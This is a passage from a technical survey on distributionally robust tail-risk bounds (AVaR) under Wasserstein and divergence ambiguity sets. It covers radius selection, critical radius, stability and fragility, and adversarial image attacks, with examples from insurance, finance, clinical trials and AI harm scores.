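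The Kullback–Leibler penalty grows only slightly faster than m, which is too slow to keep the worst case finite for heavy tails. In the heavy-tailed example with δ = 0.1, the adversary can assign a probability of about 0.3% to losses above a million, which puts the mean loss above 3,000. It can also assign a probability of about 0.14% to losses above 10¹², which puts the mean above a billion. The adversary can raise the mean without limit, even with a smaller radius. Deo shows that the same happens with light tails that fall more slowly than an exponential tail. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, call such worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

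These infinities arise only when the reference is a fitted distribution with an unbounded tail. If the reference is a test set, no divergence ball can raise AVaR above the highest recorded loss, so the bound fails to account for larger losses.

Blanchet and Murthy's own remedy is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and includes Kullback–Leibler as the case α = 1. For α above 1, the worst-case tail index is the original index times (α − 1)/α. At α = 5, an index of 3 becomes 2.4. The analyst can therefore limit how much heavier the tail becomes by choosing α, but it always becomes heavier.

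### Extrapolating from a less rare level

Deo wants a worst case that grows at the same rate as the true AVaR. He first needs a reference distribution that extends beyond the data, which he takes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare extremes. Its central result here is that, under weak conditions, losses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem and notes that only the few observations in the tail help with the extrapolation.

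For a heavy tail, Deo's method has four steps:

1. Choose a tail fraction β₀ that is less rare than the target β, and find the loss v that a share β₀ of the data exceeds.
2. Estimate γ from the losses above v. The Hill estimator takes the logarithm of each loss divided by v, averages these logarithms, and inverts the average.
3. Keep the data below v and replace everything above it with a power law, P(loss > x) = β₀ × (x/v)^(−γ).
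4. Compute the worst-case AVaR over a divergence ball around this distribution, with the penalty φ(m) = e^(m−1) − m.

With 500 claims, about 22 determine the tail at β₀ = 0.045. The target may be β = 0.001, which corresponds to half a claim.

The exponential penalty in step 4 excludes heavier tails. The next table gives the largest factor by which an adversary can raise the probability of exceeding a given loss, for Deo's heavy-tailed distribution and δ = 0.1. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each ball, so the useful comparison is between the two columns.

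| Ball | Loss exceeded once in a million | Loss exceeded once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 12,000 | 6.8 million |
| χ² | 450 | 14,000 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 420 | 35,000 |
| Exponential penalty | 12.5 | 19.4 |

With the exponential penalty, the factor grows only logarithmically with rarity, which is too slow to change the tail index. Deo calls sets with this property rate-preserving. For heavy tails, the ratio of the logarithms of worst-case and true AVaR tends to 1. For light tails, where he extrapolates with a different formula, the ratio of the AVaRs themselves tends to 1. Both limits hold uniformly over a range of radii and thresholds, so the user doesn't have to tune either precisely.

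The table below compares the worst cases with the true AVaR of Deo's two distributions at β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The Wasserstein row comes from the closed form, and the other rows come from Deo's calculations.

| Ball | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential penalty, extrapolated tail | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
| χ², extrapolated tail | 1.9 × | 1.4 × |
| χ², normal distribution as reference | 0.3 × | 0.7 × |
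| Wasserstein, order 1, exact tail | 1.6 × | 4.2 × |

If the reference distribution's tail is too light, the bound can fall below the true risk. With the normal distribution as the reference, even the worst-case AVaR in the ball understates the true AVaR by 70% in the heavy-tailed case.

### Danish fires and industry portfolios

Deo tried the method on the Danish claims. He took 30 windows of 200 consecutive claims, computed the worst-case AVaR from each with δ = 0.05, and compared it with the plain AVaR of the full record. At β = 0.03, where a window's tail is six claims, the worst-case AVaR was at or above the full-record AVaR in 26 of the 30 windows and below the χ² figure in the same 26. In the other four it was below the full-record AVaR, but by much less than the figure from a normal reference distribution was.

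His second dataset contains daily returns on the 48 Fama–French industry portfolios, a standard set of US stock indices, over 5,982 days from July 2004 to December 2024. The loss is what an agent would pay out if it insured several firms that hold these portfolios. The method, applied to 150-day windows, gave a value at or above the full-record AVaR in 27 of 30 cases. In those cases, it overshot by 30% to 50% less than the χ² ball did.

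These are good results for such short windows, but the test is mild. A 3% tail is not very rare. Neighbouring fire windows start 60 claims apart and share 140 of their 200 claims, so the 30 results are far from independent. Deo treats the windows as a check on stability. The stock windows don't overlap, and they cover calm years as well as the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so they contain some real change. But in both cases the benchmark is the same record that supplied the windows, and no new kind of loss enters between estimation and testing.

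In one simulation, the Wasserstein bound was often too low. Deo drew 500 losses from a heavy-tailed distribution with 10% of the cases replaced by lognormal losses, and repeated this 100 times. An order-1 ball of radius 0.05 around the sample gave a worst-case AVaR at or above the true one in only 60% to 70% of runs, compared with 87% to 93% for his own method. The closed form was correct, but a sample of 500 often misses the largest losses, so its nominal AVaR is too low, and the radius was too small to make up for that. A Wasserstein bound with a fixed radius can therefore be far too high for one tail fraction and sample and too low for another.

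Birghila and colleagues applied a Wasserstein ball to the Danish claims. Their ground metric was the difference between losses raised to the power 1.5, which increases the distance to large losses. They set the radius to 3.2, the distance between the fitted distribution and the data. The worst-case tail lay only slightly above the 95% confidence interval of the fitted tail, a less alarming result than the growth rates might suggest. They conclude that the generalized Pareto model fits these data well.

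The confidence interval for the tail index is very wide: their settings for a second ball imply a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4.4. If we extrapolate with a pure power law from the loss that 5% of claims exceed to the loss that 0.01% exceed, an index of 4.4 multiplies the loss by 4, an index of 2.03 by 21, and an index of 1.3 by about 110. A set that preserves the growth rate of the estimated tail therefore also preserves the error in that estimate.

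Blanchet and Murthy make a similar point about extreme value theory in general, citing a warning that its extrapolations rest on assumptions nobody can verify and that the usual error margins should be treated as lower limits. In one of their examples, plain extrapolation severely underestimates the quantile. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) controls the probability that an estimate understates the tail risk. That helps with sampling error but doesn't protect against a different tail in deployment.

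### A new kind of loss

Suppose the insurer in the heavy-tailed example starts to cover chemical plants, so that one claim in 10,000 comes from a plant and costs 1,000, and the rest are distributed as before. This shift has an order-1 Wasserstein distance of at most 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so it lies in the ball of radius 0.1. At β = 0.0001, the AVaR after the shift is at least 1,000. The bound of 1,094 is less than 10% above the AVaR after this ordinary change, although it is more than 11 times the nominal AVaR of 94.

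Deo's set does not include the shift caused by the plants. Even if its reference is the exact old tail, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case AVaR of at most about 220 at this tail fraction. The old data contain no plants, and the exponential penalty is very large for a distribution that raises the probability of a loss of 1,000 as much as the plants do. The method assumes that deployment keeps roughly the tail shape of the data, which is reasonable for an insurer whose business stays the same but much harder to defend for a model that will get new users and new kinds of request.

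Whether the Wasserstein bound is too pessimistic therefore depends on whether such a shift could happen. If it could, it would be wrong to use a lower figure or to shrink δ as β falls. Deo notes that tuning the radius to the tail fraction can restore the balance between the two terms, but the size of the shift in deployment doesn't depend on which tail fraction the analyst looks at.

If the insurer can rule out some shifts, excluding them explicitly is better. When no policy pays more than 500, the analyst can restrict the ball to losses up to 500, and the worst-case AVaR can't exceed that at any β. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes another option, which is to use balls that limit the average distance of the longest moves instead of the average over all moves. Suppose the longest 1% of moves may average at most δ = 0.1.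 Any tail group of share β below 0.01 then moves by at most 0.01 × δ/β on average. At β = 0.0001 the added term is 10, and the bound is 104 instead of 1,094.

This smaller ball makes no assumption about the shape of the tail and still allows some heavy-tailed distributions, but it excludes the chemical plants because their longest 1% of moves average about 10. The bound still grows in proportion to 1/β once β is small enough. The gain comes entirely from the claim that very few inputs will change much.

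### What remains when the score has a maximum

Growth rates matter little for a harm score between 0 and 1, because neither the nominal nor the worst-case AVaR can exceed 1. Instead, the same added term limits how rare a tail can be before the bound stops being useful. For a ball of order p on the scores, the bound is vacuous whenever β ≤ δᵖ, no matter how large the test set is or how well the model does on it.

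Extreme value theory also covers scores with a maximum, for which the shape parameter is negative and the fitted tail ends at a finite point. Blanchet and Murthy show that a Rényi ball keeps this endpoint and only makes scores close to it more likely. If the endpoint estimated from a model's test scores is 0.7, no distribution in the ball produces a score of 0.8, even if inputs missing from the evaluation would cause one.

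A pass/fail score has no tail shape to extrapolate, since all failures score exactly 1. Applying extreme value theory therefore requires a graded quantity that underlies the score, such as the distance to a safety limit or, in forecasts for language models, the probability of a harmful answer to each query.

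## Setting the radius: sampling error, real shift and the critical radius

Every bound so far took the radius δ as given. A correct bound covers deployment only if the deployment distribution lies inside the ball, so choosing the radius matters as much as calculating the bound. The centre of the ball is uncertain too, because the tester has only a test set drawn from the evaluation distribution.

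Two gaps therefore separate the test set from deployment. Sampling error is the gap between the test set and the evaluation distribution, and real shift is the gap between the evaluation distribution and the deployment distribution. More tests reduce the sampling error but not the shift.

### How far a test set lies from its source

Suppose for now that the input distribution does not shift. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) gives the radius that follows from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. For inputs with d > 2 dimensions, if very distant inputs are rare enough, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of n test inputs and the distribution they were drawn from is with high probability at most a constant times n^(−1/d). In one dimension, the rate is n^(−1/2).

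| Dimension of the inputs | n^(−1/d), or n^(−1/2) for d = 1, with 10,000 tests | Tests needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 0.046 | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as many |
| 50 | 0.83 | about 10¹⁵ times as many |

The constant depends on the confidence level and on how quickly inputs become rarer with distance, a rate the tester seldom knows. Guo calls this radius safe but not necessarily tight, because it doesn't take the collected data into account.

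The rate is so slow because, in high dimensions, the gap between a fresh input and the nearest test input stays large even with a huge test set. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in mean between the two distributions over all scores with Lipschitz constant 1. One such score is the distance from an input to the nearest test input. This score is zero on every test input, and its mean on fresh inputs is the average gap, so the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as that average.

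A tester cares instead about one fixed harm score, whose average over n test inputs differs from the true mean by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the dimension. Fournier and Guillin's radius is so large because it covers every possible score at once. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have used this difference. Some dropped the requirement that the ball contain the true distribution, and in 2023 Gao proved dimension-free guarantees for broad classes of losses.

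Most of these results assume that the radius shrinks to zero as the test set grows, so they address overfitting but not a lasting shift. Li and colleagues name an exception by Azizian and co-authors, also from 2023, which allows a radius that doesn't shrink. The dual form from the neural-network calculations shows how this can work. Once the multiplier λ and the threshold u are fixed, each test input contributes a single number to the bound, so the tester only has to estimate an ordinary mean and can use the whole radius δ for the shift. If the tester tries twenty values of λ, each gets a twentieth of the permitted chance of error.

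### Ten cases in the tail

Freedom from the dimension doesn't make a rare tail easy to estimate. With 10,000 tests and β = 0.001, the tail holds ten cases.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives an idea of the error. Take scores between 0 and 1 and fix a threshold u in advance that a share β of scores exceeds. The excess over u is then zero except in a share β of cases, and never more than 1 − u. The standard error of its mean is at most (1 − u)√(β/n), and dividing by β gives

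standard error of the estimated AVaR ≤ (1 − u)/√(nβ)

The denominator is the square root of the number of tail cases. With 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1 at β = 0.01 and 0.32 at β = 0.001, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The error is smaller if the tail scores are similar, but at β = 0.001 there are only ten of them, which is weak evidence that they are.

Covering the same error with an order-1 radius would loosen the bound far more. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality implies that the test scores are within about 0.0136 of their source distribution at 95% confidence. Dividing by β = 0.01 adds 1.36 to the bound, which makes it vacuous because no score exceeds 1. The increase is this large because the radius allows an adversary to concentrate the whole sampling error in the tail, whereas real sampling error is spread over all the scores.

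Even finding where the tail starts takes a minimum number of tests. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this minimum for conformal prediction, which ranks past scores and uses one of them as a limit for new ones. The probability that all n scores miss the worst β share is (1 − β)ⁿ, so getting it below 5% takes 299 scores at β = 0.01 and 2,995 at β = 0.001. With fewer, the highest score may well lie below the true value-at-risk, and the method can't give a finite limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which is common but cruder, requires about 1.5 million scores at β = 0.001. Either way, the limit marks only the start of the tail, and AVaR also depends on how bad the scores beyond it are.

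### Adding the shift

Long and colleagues show how the two gaps combine. They work with a ball of order infinity on the scores. If the test scores lie within r of the evaluation distribution, and the deployment scores lie within η of the evaluation distribution, then the deployment scores lie within r + η of the test scores. This is the triangle inequality: a detour through the evaluation distribution is never shorter than the direct route. Their limit on the quantile is accordingly

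quantile in deployment ≤ quantile of the test scores + r + η

The inequality holds for Wasserstein distances of every order, so the same split applies to AVaR. If we measure distances between inputs, the added term becomes L(r + η)/β^(1/p).

Their formula for r has a practical flaw, which they acknowledge. It divides by the lowest density of scores anywhere on the scale, and harm scores are often very sparse near the top. If 1% of scores lie above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the density in that range averages 0.0125. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, r is then at least 1.09, which is longer than the scale. Long and colleagues note that people therefore tune r in practice and lose the guarantee.

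Their alternative is more useful and doesn't require knowing the density. It replaces r with a correction to the rank, picking a somewhat higher test score than the plain quantile, and then adds η for the shift. As in the dual form, statistics account for the sampling error and the radius covers only the shift.

Choosing η is the harder problem, and an experiment by Long and colleagues shows why the choice matters. They used 1,000 clean images from ImageNet, a standard collection, to set a limit that the classifier's error score should stay within in 90% of cases. They then tested the limit on images with noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. With no allowance for shift, the score stayed within the limit for 87% of images at the mildest level of noise and 50% at the harshest.

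The researchers next let every score move by up to 0.002 and a further 2% of scores move anywhere, which combines a ball of order infinity with contamination. They had picked these values so that one of their methods reached 90% coverage at the mildest level of damage. The best usable version, with the rank correction, kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels of all three kinds of damage but lost it as the damage got worse. The version that instead used a radius to handle sampling error had to include all 1,000 possible labels in 34% of trials, even for the mildest blur. An allowance fitted to a mild shift also covered slightly larger shifts, but the researchers could not have learned from the clean images how severe the damage would be.

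### Learning from earlier shifts

A tester with data from several hospitals, seasons or model releases can measure the distances between them and choose a radius that would have covered most of those distances. Campi and colleagues did something similar for the stalling aircraft, sizing their perturbations from the differences between flights.

A rank argument shows how much history this requires. Suppose a tester has measured T past shifts, and the next one is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the T + 1 shifts is equally likely. The next shift then exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(T + 1). To be 95% confident that the next shift will not exceed the largest past one, the tester needs at least 19 past shifts. Four past shifts support only 80% confidence, and a new product may have none.

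Guo tested radii set from past periods on portfolios of 49 US industries and of ten exchange-traded funds between 2007 and 2025. Each month, the method used the previous three years of daily returns, compared earlier 126-day blocks with the 21 days that followed, and set a radius for the coming month. Because the true distribution of returns is unknown, the next block of returns stood in for it. With a Gaussian forecast at the centre and a safety margin, a ball of that radius contained the next block in 94.0% of months for the industries and 95.4% for the funds, against a target of 95%. A separate check on the certified limits succeeded in 91.7% and 98.6% of months, respectively. These results are decent for a period that includes the 2008 crash, but Guo makes no formal claim of coverage because market months are not exchangeable.

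In a simulated series of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a fixed radius contained the true distribution only 59% of the time and never recovered. A rule that adjusted its radius as results came in reached 95% and recovered 123 steps after the change. Such a rule is attractive when errors are frequent and minor, but much less so when harms are rare and serious, because it adjusts in response to misses, and a single miss may be the accident the tester wanted to avoid.

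Past drift also leaves out attackers, who can aim their changes at the model's weak points.

### Measuring the inputs in use

If the model is already running, perhaps in a pilot, the tester can measure the actual shift by comparing the inputs the model receives with the test inputs. This requires no harm scores for the model's answers.

Even two samples from the same distribution lie some distance apart, and in 50 dimensions that distance barely falls as the samples grow, because of the slow rate described at the start of this section. On average the measured distance is at least as large as the true one, so the error is in the safe direction, but the resulting radius may be too large to be useful. Subtracting a typical distance between two samples from the same source gives a more realistic figure, but it is no longer an upper limit. Another option is to measure the distance on only a few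 features, such as rainfall and brightness. The harm score then has to be Lipschitz in those features alone, and choosing the features is even harder for prompts.

Like a test set, a query log may contain no examples of a rare and dangerous new kind of query, and the measured distance then doesn't account for it. The log also covers only past use, and next month's users may differ.

### Learning a radius across tasks

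Guo's main proposal is to train a model to predict the radius from features such as the sample size and the volatility. Each training task consists of a data set and the distribution it was drawn from. In simulations that distribution is known, so one can calculate the radius the task would have needed and use it as the training target.

Predictions can be too low, and a conformal step corrects them:

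1. Set aside tasks that the predictor has not seen, say 99 of them.
2. For each, subtract the predicted radius from the one it needed.
3. Sort the differences and take the 95th smallest.
4. Add it to the prediction for the new task, and replace a negative result with zero.

If the new task is exchangeable with the 99, its true distribution lies inside the ball with at least 95% probability. In simulated portfolio problems, the correction raised containment from 80.9% to 95.3%. The average radius was 0.138, compared with 1.119 for a fixed radius that contained every case. In a simpler stocking problem with 25,000 test tasks, containment was 95.5% overall. It ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across types of demand and sample sizes, so a tester with one particular kind of task can't rely on the overall figure.

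In the experiment more relevant to deployment, Guo changed the tasks themselves and compared two ways of centring the ball, both with the conformal correction and a 95% target. One used a neural network that adapted its forecast to the context of each task, while the other used the plain sample and ignored the context.

| Condition | Learned conditional model | Plain sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts like those in training | 94.7% | 95.3% |
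| Unseen low contexts | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Unseen high contexts | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Deliberately wrong model | 19.4% | 68.9% |
| All conditions | 70.3% | 88.8% |

The learned model performed well in familiar contexts but failed in unfamiliar ones, where a tester would most need it. Adding a safety margin raised its total to only 81.4%. The percentages are approximate because Guo used a smoothed substitute for the exact Wasserstein distance, which takes too long to compute in several dimensions. In a small check on the related portfolio study, the substitute differed from the exact distance by about 25% on average. An error of this size could change individual figures, but it probably doesn't account for 19.4%.

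A tester who learns the radius from earlier tasks doesn't need to know the size of the next shift, but must assume that the next task is of the same kind as the earlier ones. That assumption is in doubt when a model is used in a new way.

### Declaring a radius in a clinical trial

Another option is to state a radius and show how the conclusion depends on it. Kimura and Tamano (2026) do this for clinical trials in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. When patients for a control group are hard to find, researchers sometimes borrow controls from an older trial. Those controls may differ from the new trial's patients in ways that no one measured, and a difference in the wrong direction can make a useless drug look effective.

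The method assumes that the older controls lie within a declared order-1 radius of the current ones. The ground metric adds the difference in patient characteristics to the difference in outcome. For an unbounded outcome, the mean can then shift by at most ρ within a radius of ρ, which is the earlier closed form with β = 1 and L = 1. The test subtracts the largest bias that the borrowed patients could cause, and the method sets the number of borrowed patients to maximize the chance of detecting a real effect.

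In simulations, Kimura and Tamano set the radius to 1.5 times the estimated distance between the earlier and current patients. When the two groups matched, the chance of detecting a real effect was 77%, compared with 40% without the earlier patients' data. When the groups differed, pooling all the patients produced false positives in up to 100% of runs, while the new method's rate stayed at 2.7%, close to the intended 2.5%.

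They then applied it to a trial of panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, with 610 possible controls from another study. Tumours responded in 12.8% of the trial's own controls and 36.7% of the external ones, a gap of 0.239.

| Declared radius | Effective number of borrowed controls | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.150 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 0.156 |

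Kimura and Tamano describe the result at radius 0 as an optimal balance between efficiency and validity, which is hard to accept because the data had already ruled out that radius. Outcomes are part of the metric, so the distance between the two groups is at least the gap in their response rates, and a gap of 0.239 between groups of this size is far too large to be due to chance. The same gap rules out a radius of 0.05. The table is still valuable because readers can see which assumption each estimate depends on and reject the assumptions that don't hold.

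### When the inputs stay the same and the harm changes

The trial data exposed the gap only because the comparison included outcomes. A tester who compares only inputs can miss a more basic change, in which previously harmless behaviour becomes harmful for the same input.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicine, and a health agency halves the maximum safe dose of a common drug. If users keep asking the same questions and getting the same answers, the distance between the old and new inputs is zero, but some of the answers are now dangerous. No one could detect this change from past input shifts, logs of current queries, or radii learned from either.

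The bound can include such changes if the tester gives them a budget of their own. If at most a share ε of deployed cases changes in this way, and each score rises by at most h, the scores move by at most ε × h in total. At order 1 this gives

worst-case AVaR ≤ nominal AVaR + (L × δ + ε × h)/β

In the running example, with a nominal AVaR of 0.20, β = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.002, the bound was 0.40. If one case in a thousand can also go from harmless to maximally harmful, the bound rises to 0.50.

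A ball on the scores would cover both kinds of change at once, but the tester would have to justify its radius in units of harm. It is easier to measure changes in scoring directly, by having experts rescore the old test inputs by the current standard. The difference between the old and new scores shows how much the harm score has changed so far. The radius ε then has to cover only future changes.

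### The critical radius

None of these sources gives a radius that a tester can fully trust. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. It often makes sense to calculate how large a shift the model could withstand instead of choosing a radius first.

Suppose the people responsible for a model accept a worst-case AVaR of at most 0.5. Solving the closed form for δ gives, at order 1,

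critical radius ≥ β × (limit − nominal AVaR)/L

With β = 0.01, a nominal AVaR of 0.2 and L = 1, this is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The limit holds for every shift up to that size, provided L is an upper bound on the slope. It might also hold for larger shifts, because the closed form can overstate the worst case. If the closed form is exact, the critical radius is exactly 0.003.

A Wasserstein shift of 0.003 at order 1 could mean that all inputs moved by 0.003, that 1% of them moved by 0.3, or that 0.3% of them moved by a full unit. If a fraction β of inputs moves, order p uses β^(1/p) in place of β, so moving 1% of inputs by 0.3 gives a shift of 0.03 at order 2, which isn't comparable with the order 1 figure.

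Models can rank differently by critical radius than by test results. In the earlier example, Model C had a nominal AVaR of 0.20 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, while Model D had 0.25 and 0.5. With an AVaR limit of 0.5, C is certified up to a radius of 0.003 and D up to 0.01 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.005. Estimation errors also affect the radius. If sampling error means that C's nominal AVaR could be 0.30, its certified radius falls to 0.002, and overestimating its Lipschitz constant by a factor of two would halve the radius.

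For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the critical radius depends on the inputs' distances to failure instead of L. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the worst-case AVaR at β = 0.01 reached 0.5 at δ = 0.002, so the critical radius for an AVaR limit of 0.5 is 0.002. If the limit were instead a failure probability of 2%, the adversary would have to move all 90 inputs at distance 0.5 from failure and another 100 at distance 5, and the critical radius would be 0.0545.

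*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls measures of this kind more intuitive and interpretable than a worst case over a set whose size has to be fixed beforehand. They let the tester compute the critical radius first and decide afterwards whether it is large enough. To judge a radius of 0.003, the tester has to compare it with past measured shifts. If the inputs moved by 0.0005 in each of the last few seasons, the radius is six times as large as those shifts. If they moved by 0.004 in one of those seasons, the formula can't certify the model even for a shift that has already happened.

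### The stability criterion

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, develop this idea for mean losses. They measure a model's stability by the smallest change to the data that raises its average loss to a chosen threshold, so a larger value means a more stable model. The change can move inputs, as a Wasserstein shift does, or give some inputs more weight than others, as in a divergence ball. Two parameters set how heavily each kind of change counts, and setting one to infinity rules out that kind.

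Weighting matters because a shift often makes familiar difficult cases more common instead of introducing new ones. But weighting alone can't introduce new failures, so a model that fails on no test input looks perfectly stable.

For pass/fail losses, the calculation needs only the distance from each test input to the nearest failing input, and finding the criterion is then a convex problem in one variable. To apply a limit of r on AVaR, the tester sets the failure-rate threshold at r × β.

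Blanchet and colleagues compared small neural networks on three tasks: predicting incomes in California, public health insurance in the same state, and deaths among 6,882 Covid patients in Brazil. They trained each network with ordinary training, with adversarial training (on inputs altered to raise the loss), and with a method that emphasises cases with a high loss. On the income task, the last two methods were much more stable than ordinary training. Across the tasks, adversarial training did better when moving inputs carried a low penalty, and the method that emphasises high losses did better when reweighting carried a low penalty. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which kind of shift the tester penalises less, and the criterion doesn't determine that choice.

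They also let only one feature change at a time, to find which features most easily push the error rate to 40%. For income, a marker for American Indian people was among the most sensitive features in both models they examined. The neural network was about 72% accurate for the worst-served racial group, compared with 82% overall. Adversarial training on that marker alone improved the group's accuracy more than training on all the racial features did. This is probably the paper's most practical result, because developers can use it to decide what to repair.

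Two limits matter for a safety claim. For neural networks, the algorithm searches for bad inputs by gradient ascent. If it misses one, it overestimates the change needed to make the model fail, so the model appears more stable than it is. The metric in these experiments also treats any change to a case's correct label as infinitely large, so it doesn't cover a new dosage rule that changes the correct answer to the same question.

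### Fragility

A critical radius describes one point on the curve of worst-case harm, and a model may get much worse just beyond it. The fragility measure, which Li and colleagues take from a decision method called robust satisficing, describes the slope instead. One chooses a reference level τ and finds the smallest number k for which

mean loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from the nominal distribution to Q)

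holds for every distribution Q. No radius is necessary, because the permitted loss simply grows with the distance.

The same definition works with AVaR in place of the mean. For a ball of order 1 on scores between 0 and 1, with β = 0.01 and a nominal AVaR of 0.20, the worst case is 0.20 + 100δ until it reaches 1 at δ = 0.008. With τ = 0.20, the fragility is 100. Raising τ to 0.50 allows a flatter line that meets the worst-case curve only where the curve reaches 1, so the fragility k falls to (1 − 0.50)/0.008 = 62.5. A tester who reports a low fragility has to report τ with it, because a high enough τ gives any model a low fragility.

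Li and colleagues compare using fragility to choose decisions with the usual approach of minimising the worst case in a ball. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, their theory favours the ball. If the direction is known but the size may be badly underestimated, fragility can give the tighter bound on the excess loss. Simulations of a two-product stocking problem agreed with this. In a larger problem, where shops order stock in advance and transfer it later, the fragility method had lower costs when advance orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the growth in demand. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and reversed when the planner had overestimated the growth.

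If the radius δ is too small, the deployment distribution lies outside the ball, and their bound shows that the extra loss depends on how far outside it is. For AVaR at order 1, each unit of distance beyond δ can increase the harm by as much as L/β. In the running example, underestimating the shift by 0.001 means the true AVaR can exceed the reported bound by as much as 0.1.

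## Adversarially chosen inputs: which attackers fit inside the ball

The bound allows for inputs chosen because the model fails on them, but a radius based on past drift may not cover attackers. The worst case in a Wasserstein ball is already the most harmful shift the radius allows, so an attacker who stays inside the ball can't raise AVaR above the bound, even with full knowledge of the model and the test set. Whether the attacker stays inside depends on what limits the attack. The limit might be the size of each change, the total effort, or the share of traffic the attacker controls, or there might be no limit that anyone can write down in advance.

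### A small change to every input

The best-studied attacker alters each input by at most ε. Interest in such attacks grew after researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

If an attacker moves each input by at most ε, the attacked distribution lies in the order-infinity Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the evaluation distribution. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that the worst-case mean loss over this ball is the average of the highest loss within ε of each input, the same quantity that standard adversarial training minimises.

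Such an attack adds at most Lε to AVaR, so with ε = 0.002 the bound in the running example is 0.202. The order-1 ball of the same radius gives a bound of 0.40, because it also contains attackers that do much more harm.

The limit ε makes sense for attackers who have to go unnoticed, such as someone who tampers with a road sign that must still look normal to other drivers. Nothing keeps people who write their own prompts within ε of any test prompt, so a bound at order infinity doesn't cover them.

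### An average budget

An attacker with a fixed total effort can do more harm by concentrating it on a few inputs. Such attackers fit inside the order-1 ball if their budget limits the mean distance they move inputs, and inside the order-2 ball if it limits the root-mean-square distance.

To test how this freedom affects real networks, Bai and colleagues derived an attack for the Wasserstein ball itself. Earlier papers had used Wasserstein balls to motivate training methods but evaluated the trained networks only against attackers with a fixed limit per image. At order 2, the new attack moves each image in proportion to the gradient of the loss at that image, scaled so that the root-mean-square move equals δ. It then repeats this in small steps.

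The table shows the average accuracy under attack of the top networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The networks were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The AutoAttack column uses a standard set of attacks and limits the change to every image. The other three columns use the order-2 ball of the same radius and differ only in the loss that the attacker tried to raise.

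| Measure of change and budget | Every image limited (AutoAttack) | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, logit ratio | Order 2, rectified logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any colour value, 8/255 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| Straight-line distance, 0.5 | 75.8% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

The logit ratio compares the network's outputs for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The rectified version is zero for any image the network already misclassifies, so the attacker doesn't waste budget on that image. With this loss, letting the attacker divide the budget unevenly lowered the networks' accuracy by another 12 to 14 percentage points.

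The other order-2 columns show that an attack can greatly overestimate worst-case accuracy. The order-2 ball contains every attack that AutoAttack could have made, so the true worst-case accuracy in the first row is at most 57.7%. Yet one search gave an estimate of 79.0%. A tester who had tried only that search's loss would have concluded that the order-2 attacker was the weaker of the two. The 45.5% figure may also be too high, since a better attack could lower it.

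These results also rule out a useful tail bound. If a misclassification counts as a harm of 1, an accuracy of 57.7% means that 42.3% of inputs fail, so the AVaR is 1 for every β up to 0.423. A network can therefore rank near the top of a robustness benchmark and still have a vacuous bound at β = 0.01 for the same budget.

Bai and colleagues also proposed a gradient-based lower limit on the remaining accuracy. Computing it and a matching upper limit took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds per 100 images, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds. But the lower limit is valid only as the budget shrinks to zero. At a budget of 8/255 per colour value, it was higher than the accuracy under attack for some networks. Later work has looked for certificates that hold at any radius, such as Chu's 2026 concave certificates.

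### The margin of a robust classifier

Against a pass/fail score, an attacker with an average budget starts with the inputs nearest to failure. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show what a classifier needs in order to withstand this. They call an input's distance to failure its margin, and prove that the worst-case error over an order-1 ball of radius δ is at most ρ exactly when

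ρ × (mean margin of the share ρ of inputs with the smallest margins) ≥ δ

This extends the earlier check on the sum of the smallest distances, which applied to finite test sets, to any data distribution. The mean on the left is an AVaR of the margin, with small margins as the bad outcomes. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the 50 smallest margins are ten zeros and 40 values of 0.5, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by ρ = 0.005 gives 0.002, the radius at which the worst-case failure probability was 0.5%.

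A classifier that minimises the worst-case error keeps the inputs closest to failure as far from it as possible on average. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a finite data set and a small enough radius, this is a maximum-margin classifier, meaning that among the classifiers with the fewest errors, it has the largest distance between the remaining inputs and failure.

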